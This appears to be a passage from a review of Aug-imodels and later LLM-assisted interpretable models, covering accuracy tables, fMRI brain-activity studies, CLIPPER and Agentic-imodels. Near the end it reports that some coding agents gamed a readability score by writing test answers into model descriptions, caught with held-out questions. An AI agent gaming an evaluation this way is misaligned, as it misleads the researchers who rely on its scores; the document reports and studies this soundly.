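These figures also leave out the phrases, which take up more space than the coefficients. If each coefficient takes 4 bytes and each phrase takes 16, the SST2 dictionary takes about 4 MB, compared with about 440 MB for BERT. The dictionary is small enough for a phone, but size alone is a weak reason to choose Aug-Linear because other language models have become small too. *EmbBERT* (2025) presents one designed to run in less than 2 MB of memory and includes SST2 among its tests.

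Dropping the trigrams that occur only once in training would shrink the dictionary further. Singh and colleagues suggest a tenfold reduction, which holds for the trigrams of three datasets. But single words and bigrams would remain, so the whole Financial Phrasebank dictionary would only halve. On SST2, few trigrams occur only once, so dropping them would shrink the dictionary very little.

Pruning the smallest coefficients works better. For models with ngrams of up to four words, removing half of the coefficients raised accuracy on Emotion and Financial Phrasebank, apparently because many of the removed entries were noise. Another way to shorten the dictionary is to fit a model with ngrams of up to four words but predict with only those of up to three, which lowered accuracy by about 2% on average. According to *Emb-GAM*, larger mismatches between fitting and prediction can reduce accuracy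 a lot, so it is usually better to refit with shorter ngrams.

The gain in speed is much larger than the reduction in size. Assigning a 20-word sentence to one of two classes takes 57 lookups and additions, which an ordinary processor does almost instantly. BERT needs several billion arithmetic operations for the same sentence.

A user can also combine Aug-Linear with finetuned BERT. Aug-Linear first labels every text, and if its probability for the chosen label is below a threshold, the text goes to BERT. When Singh and colleagues set the threshold so that Aug-Linear labeled half of the texts, accuracy was on average 0.53 percentage points lower than with BERT alone. Assigning a random half to Aug-Linear would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. The threshold reduces the loss because Aug-Linear makes most of its errors on texts where its probability is low.

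Using BERT only for the uncertain texts halves the computation, but it saves no memory because the device still has to store BERT. It also gives opaque labels to those texts, which are often the ones a doctor or regulator would most want explained. The scheme suits someone with a large volume of routine texts better than someone who has to justify every label.

### Aug-Tree's results

Singh and colleagues compared trees mainly by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. All four tasks had two classes.

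| Dataset | CART | Aug-Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.574 | 0.680 |
| Financial Phrasebank | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.599 | 0.622 |
| SST2 | 0.636 | 0.673 |

Aug-Tree beats CART on every dataset, but the gain is large only on Emotion. On Financial Phrasebank, another standard method, ID3, reached 0.795, which reduces Aug-Tree's lead there to 0.03.

A single Aug-Tree classifies film reviews poorly. Its accuracy was 61.3% on Rotten Tomatoes and 57.1% on SST2, where always guessing the most common label gives 56%. A bag of ngrams got 75.0% and 82.8% on the same datasets. The Aug-Tree reached 81.8% on Financial Phrasebank, but around 70% of that dataset is positive once the neutral sentences are removed, so always guessing positive would already do fairly well.

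This is probably because a tree checks for very few phrases. A short review may contain none of them, and all such reviews get the same prediction. A linear model, by contrast, uses every word in the review that it has a coefficient for.

Averaging 40 trees of depth 8 raised accuracy to 84.8% on Financial Phrasebank, 61.9% on Rotten Tomatoes and 61.4% on SST2. These ensembles also beat ensembles of ordinary trees on all four datasets. But on film reviews they are still much less accurate than a bag of ngrams, so the gain hardly makes up for the loss of readability.

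The LLM also contributes less to each split than the article's examples suggest. The article lists expansions of "good" such as "fine", "solid", "worthy" and "outstanding", but "good" is among the ngrams that Aug-Tree expanded most often. On average, only 0.8 suggestions survived the screen, so a typical split has one added phrase or none. This average comes from the groups of deep trees, in which most splits are near the bottom and apply to few texts. Splits near the top affect more texts and may well keep more suggestions.

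### Checks against human judgement

Singh and colleagues tested whether Aug-Linear's coefficients make sense by comparing them with sentiment scores that people had given to the same phrases. The model they tested used single words and bigrams and reached 84% accuracy on SST2. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.63, against 0.39 for a bag of bigrams. They then used the same model to compute coefficients for trigrams, which it had not been fitted on, and got a correlation of 0.71, against 0.49 for a bag of ngrams trained on trigrams.

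They describe the human scores as separate from the sentence labels used in training, but the two are closely related. SST2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 film-review sentences. *SentiWords* (2015) reports that three people rated each of the 215,154 phrases in those sentences. *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark that distributes SST2, says that it uses only sentence-level labels. But SST2 has 67,349 training items, far more than the treebank has sentences. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) counts 6,920 sentence labels for the two-class task and 76,961 labels with phrases included. Most of the training items must therefore be phrases. (Scores on SST2 are also not always comparable, since Hugging Face hosts a sentence-only version as well.)

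The phrase labels very likely come from the same human ratings. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017) describes how the organisers of one competition labelled the treebank's sentences negative if they were rated below 0.4 and positive if above 0.6, and dropped the rest. If SST2's labels were made in a similar way, many of the words and bigrams in the first test were also training items, and their training labels were based on the same ratings used in the test.

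The bag of bigrams was trained on the same items, so Aug-Linear's higher correlation is still meaningful. But the BERT model that produces Aug-Linear's embeddings was also finetuned on SST2, so Aug-Linear learned from those items twice. The trigrams in the second test were new to the linear model, but BERT had probably seen many of them with labels. This matters for phrases like "not very amusing". *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) found that training BERT on the treebank's phrases as well as its sentences helped it handle negation and words that strengthen or weaken a sentiment. A stronger test would use phrases from a different source, rated by different people.

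The tests also compare a person's rating of a whole phrase, such as "not very amusing", with the trigram's own coefficient, which is only one of six that add up to the phrase's effect in a trigram model. It would make more sense to compare the rating with the sum of all six.

For Aug-Tree, three PhD students in machine learning rated how well the added phrases matched the original ngram, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated 15 random ngrams from each dataset, and the averages ranged from 4.2 to 4.6, compared with 1.3 for randomly paired ngrams and expansions. This shows that the expansions are related to the original ngram, but random pairs are a weak baseline, and a related phrase can still be wrong for the task. On Financial Phrasebank, for example, Aug-Tree expanded "increased" to "widened" and "consolidated", although a widened loss is bad news.

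Neither check tested whether people could use a fitted model, for example to find a planted error or predict a label. That would probably be hard with the full dictionary. The words, bigrams and trigrams of SST2 make 195,188 entries, which would take more than 100 hours to read at two seconds each. The entries also overlap, so a reader could not judge most of them one at a time. Leaving out the trigrams shortens the list to 86,388 entries but lowers accuracy from 86.9% to 84%.

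An auditor can instead sort the dictionary and read the few hundred largest coefficients, or search for sensitive words such as names and nationalities. This should find most of the strong mistakes but miss a bias spread over thousands of small coefficients. Single predictions are much easier to check, since a program can rank the contributions in a short text by size, and the first few will often explain the label.

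## Use on brain recordings, reception and later methods

Singh and colleagues also used both kinds of Aug-imodel to investigate which words and phrases are associated with activity in different parts of the brain. In this scientific problem, the coefficients matter more than the predictions.

### Predicting brain activity from stories

The data come from one person who listened to hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain called voxels, and the signal rises a few seconds after the nerve cells in a voxel become active. Singh and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 95,556 voxels. Each model predicts a voxel's activity at one moment from the 20 words before it, skipping the latest four because of the delay. The researchers used 9,461 time points for fitting and 291, about ten minutes of listening, for testing.

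The stories contain 79,061 different words, bigrams and trigrams, and 71% of the trigrams occur only once. A plain linear model with all of these would have eight times as many coefficients as time points. Aug-Linear has 768 weights per voxel, so it should overfit less.

The usual measure is the correlation between predicted and measured activity, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. Averaged over all voxels, Aug-Linear's correlation was higher than those of BERT and other linear models. Aug-Linear also did better than BERT on the best-predicted 5% and 1% of voxels, which are often in well-studied regions such as the auditory cortex. But the test used only ten minutes of recordings from one person, and the ranking might differ for somebody else.

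### What the coefficients and trees suggested

The best-predicted voxel had a correlation of 0.76. The phrases with the largest coefficients for that voxel included "are you sure" and "wow I never", which Singh and colleagues interpreted as questioning, often mixed with disbelief.

They also show trees for two voxels that Aug-Tree predicted better than Aug-Linear, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.36. Both trees concern someone speaking. Activity seems to be high only when the recent words include "says" together with "me" or "you". A tree can check for such a pair however far apart the words are, while a linear model can capture it only if both words fall within one ngram.

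The correlation of 0.76 is far too high to be luck, but the results for the two Aug-Tree voxels are less certain. With 95,556 voxels and 291 test points, pure noise would produce a top correlation of about 0.25, and probably more, because successive fMRI measurements resemble each other. Singh and colleagues also picked these two voxels because Aug-Tree did better there, and a search through so many voxels will find some cases like that by chance.

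Even a reliable coefficient doesn't show what a voxel responds to. In a story, "are you sure" tends to come with dialogue, a rising tone of voice and tension between characters, and a voxel that responds to any of these could give the phrase a high coefficient. Aug-Linear also gives similar phrases similar coefficients, so a phrase can get a high one even if the listener hardly ever heard it. Singh and colleagues therefore propose using the coefficients to generate hypotheses about which texts activate a region, and testing these in new fMRI experiments.

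Somebody would also have to choose where to look. A full dictionary for every voxel would contain about 7.6 billion coefficients.

### Questions in place of phrases

The 768 numbers in a BERT embedding have no known individual meanings. For Singh's next fMRI models, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with answers to yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" Two smaller LLMs answered them for every ten-word stretch of the stories, and a linear model predicted brain activity from the answers, coded as 1 or 0. Each coefficient corresponds to one question, which can cover thousands of different phrases.

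On recordings from three people, the mean correlation was 0.116, 5% higher than BERT's and 7% lower than that of the best model built on LLaMA, a family of larger LLMs. So BERT, the opaque model that Aug-Linear had beaten, was not a very strong baseline. Benara and colleagues also report a 26% gain over Eng1000, an older readable model with 985 features that record which words tend to occur together. But another table in their paper gives averages of 0.114 and 0.097, a gain of only 18%. A version with just 29 questions slightly outperformed Eng1000, 0.122 to 0.118, on the one person for whom they report it.

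These figures are not directly comparable with Aug-Linear's results because the number of people, the amount of data and the processing differed. Benara and colleagues cite the Aug-imodels article but do not include Aug-Linear in their main comparison.

The questions are easier to read than a dictionary of phrases, but an LLM has to answer them for every new text. Benara and colleagues reduced the computation by training one smaller network to answer all 674 questions at once. Its answers matched the LLM's 88.5% of the time, and it predicted brain activity almost as well. However, the network is opaque, so nobody can trace why it labels a passage as describing a physical action. Only the step from the answers to the predicted brain activity is transparent, so the model falls outside the definition of an Aug-imodel.

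### Testing explanations in the scanner

*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of follow-up experiment that the Aug-imodels article had called for, but one that began with an opaque model. The researchers fitted a linear model for each voxel on an LLM's internal activity as it processed the stories. They then used each model to predict the voxel's response to a large catalogue of words, bigrams and trigrams, and selected those with the highest predicted response. An LLM summarised these in a short phrase, such as "food preparation", and wrote new stories in which each paragraph matched one voxel's phrase. The three people then returned to the scanner and read the new stories.

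Of the 51 voxels tested, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others, so the explanations were often right. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations, while the estimated maximum for most voxels was between 0.4 and 0.7, so the explanations were often incomplete.

Picking out the phrases with the highest predictions is much like reading the top entries in an Aug-Linear dictionary, but these phrases describe an opaque model, so the summary is a post hoc explanation. This limitation matters less here than it would for a bank, because the experiment tests the explanation directly on the brain, as Oh recommends.

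The main results don't include a test of either hypothesis from 2023. The closest finding is that a small region in the right prefrontal cortex responds to words for dialogue, such as "said" and "told". This fits loosely with the two Aug-Tree voxels, but it doesn't show that "says" has to come with "me" or "you".

Antonello and colleagues also found a way to tell which explanations to trust. They fitted each voxel's model twice, using embeddings from a different LLM each time, and compared the two rankings of the phrases. The more closely the rankings agreed, the better the new stories worked. Anyone using Aug-Linear to study a phenomenon could easily run the same check with two embedding models.

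A successful test does not rule out other explanations. One voxel's phrase was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think the voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. They also tried to separate three neighbouring regions that all respond to places. Stories with location names activated one region more than the other two, and, surprisingly, stories with unappetizing foods did the same for another. The stories for the third region activated all three. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, which announces that Nature Neuroscience has accepted the paper, gives a more favourable account in which the method "teased the three apart".

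### The 35-question model and its critic

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, combined the two approaches. They started with 606 questions and kept the 35 that were most consistently useful. Their model predicted fMRI activity 12% better than LLaMA embeddings on average. To check the coefficients, they scanned one person reading stories written around each question. For 33 of the 35 questions, voxels with high coefficients tended to respond more to the matching paragraphs. The correlation between coefficients and responses averaged only 0.16 over the whole brain, but 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels.

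An independent reviewer in *Open reviews* (2026) liked the work but doubted that the 35 questions beat LLaMA. LLaMA was clearly better for one of the three original participants, and the questions' advantage for a second disappeared when the comparison used all voxels instead of a compressed version of the data. Singh, Antonello and colleagues had also given LLaMA only ten words of context. They considered this fair because the questions covered ten words too, but the reviewer considered it a handicap. On recordings from electrodes placed on the brain, the questions did poorly unless the model also had features describing the sound. The reviewer would accept that the questions perform about as well as LLaMA on fMRI and are easier to interpret.

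The reviewer's other objection, that a readable model describes the brain in whatever terms the researcher chose, also applies to Aug-Linear. If one of the questions is whether a passage describes a journey, the model will produce a map of "journey" voxels, but a different set of questions could predict brain activity just as well and produce different maps. Aug-Linear's terms are phrases, and a list of phrases associated with a voxel's activity doesn't explain what the voxel does with them.

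Singh's group now seems to have replaced Aug-Linear for this purpose. Singh, Antonello and colleagues mention Aug-imodels only as loosely related work, and Microsoft's project page for this research, *automated brain explanations*, covers the question models and the causal tests but not Aug-imodels.

### Other ways to build readable models with LLMs

Other researchers have had LLMs supply different parts of a readable model. LLM-based Symbolic Programs, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, arranges plain-language instructions in a decision tree, and an LLM applies them to each new input. FeatLLM, from 2024, has an LLM write rules from a few labelled examples, and a simple classifier uses those rules as features. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) goes further with CLIPPER, in which the LLM writes the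 rules that make up the finished classifier.

| Method | What the LLM supplies | Uses the LLM to predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Aug-Linear | Embeddings of phrases | No |
| Aug-Tree | Similar phrases for each split | No |
| Yes-or-no questions | Questions and answers | Yes |
| LLM-based Symbolic Programs | Instructions and judgements at each branch | Yes |
| FeatLLM | Rules that serve as features | No |
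| CLIPPER | Complete rules, written as code | No |

FeatLLM's models can be long. According to Kumar and colleagues, most FeatLLM experiments used 200 rules per class, while CLIPPER averaged about ten rules in total on tables with 2,000 training rows.

CLIPPER borrows its procedure from SLIPPER, a rule learner from 1999. It gives every training text an equal weight, draws a sample of up to 100 labelled texts and asks the LLM for one rule that picks out positive texts. The rule is a short Python function that can search for words or patterns. The program then runs the rule on all the training texts and adds up the weights of the positive texts it matches, p, and the negative texts it matches, q. The rule's score is

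α = ½ log((p + ε)/(q + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If p is 0.30 and q is 0.05, the score is about 0.90. The program next multiplies the weights of the matched positive texts by e⁻ᵅ, or 0.41, and those of the matched negative texts by eᵅ, or 2.4. The next sample will therefore contain more of the texts that the rules so far get wrong. To label a new text, the program adds the scores of all the rules that match it to a constant and checks whether the total is positive.

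Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on two sets of spam and three sets of review sentences. The table shows the percentage of errors after training on 750 texts. HS-Tree is a decision tree that makes less extreme predictions when a branch contains few training texts.

| Dataset | CLIPPER | SLIPPER | HS-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| YouTube spam | 8.3 | 34.0 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
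| IMDb reviews | 24.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 19.6 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Mean | 14.8 | 26.0 | 21.3 |

Most of the gain over SLIPPER comes from the LLM's choice of words. When Kumar and colleagues restricted CLIPPER to checking whether certain words occur, the only kind of check SLIPPER can make, its mean error was 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points below SLIPPER's. This is encouraging for Aug-Tree, which also relies on an LLM to identify which words belong together.

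However, the LLM may have been trained on these old datasets, so Kumar and colleagues added a set of economics abstracts whose labels appeared after its training data ended. On this set, CLIPPER had an error rate of 6.9% and SLIPPER 8.4%, but the restricted version of CLIPPER did slightly worse than SLIPPER, at 9.0%. Part of the earlier gain may have come from the LLM memorizing the old datasets. Another possible explanation is that an LLM's general knowledge helps more with words of praise and complaint than with the topic of an economics paper.

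Kumar and colleagues cite Aug-imodels as earlier work in which an LLM supplies features, but do not list Aug-Linear or Aug-Tree among their baselines for text, so there is no direct evidence about which method is more accurate. The baselines they list are rule and tree learners, which perform poorly on reviews. Singh and colleagues found that trees did far worse on film reviews than a plain linear bag-of-ngrams model. Comparing CLIPPER with such a model would make its results more informative.

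CLIPPER's prompts contain labelled training texts, whereas Aug-Tree sends the LLM only short phrases. To keep its data private, a hospital would probably have to run CLIPPER with an LLM on its own computers. That may not reduce accuracy much, since on tabular data a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, had an error rate within 1.5 points of the best LLM tested.

### Models for agents to read

In 2023 Singh and colleagues designed Aug-imodels by hand for people to read. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe Aug-imodels as a hand-designed method and instead have coding agents, LLMs that write and run programs by themselves, invent new kinds of model for other agents to read and use. These models predict quantities from tables, and they leave text for future work.

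An agent repeatedly rewrites a model's code and receives two scores, one for the model's accuracy on 65 datasets and one for its readability. To measure readability, the program fits the model to artificial data and gives an LLM only the model's printed description. The LLM then answers questions such as what the model predicts for a certain input, and the score is the share it gets right.

One of the new models, HingeEBM, predicted nearly as well as TabPFN, the most accurate opaque model in the comparison. It scored 0.71 for readability, while TabPFN scored 0.17. Ordinary linear regression scored 0.69, so HingeEBM improves on older readable models mostly in accuracy.

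Singh, Tan and colleagues then gave ten of the new models to four data-analysis agents and tested them on BLADE, a benchmark that compares an agent's analysis of a dataset with one by human experts. The agents' average scores rose by between 8% and 73%. GitHub's Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most. Codex running GPT-5.3, which was already the strongest, gained the least, so today's better agents may benefit less. Telling the agents to use the older imodels package changed their scores by less than 3%, so the gains seem to come from the new models. An LLM graded the agents' analyses, though it had the experts' analyses for comparison.

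Some agents cheated on the readability score by writing the answers to the test questions into the model's description, which Singh, Tan and colleagues detected with 157 questions that the agents had not seen. Even without cheating, the score can be misleading because the description does not always match the model. HingeEBM, for example, prints a simple linear equation but predicts with a more complicated function, so Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations applies to its equation, though not to Aug-Linear's dictionary.

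The score also measures only how readable a model is to an LLM. Singh, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well this carries over to people, and suggest user studies. An LLM can work through a dense table of coefficients that most people would give up on, so a high score does not show that a doctor or regulator could follow the model.
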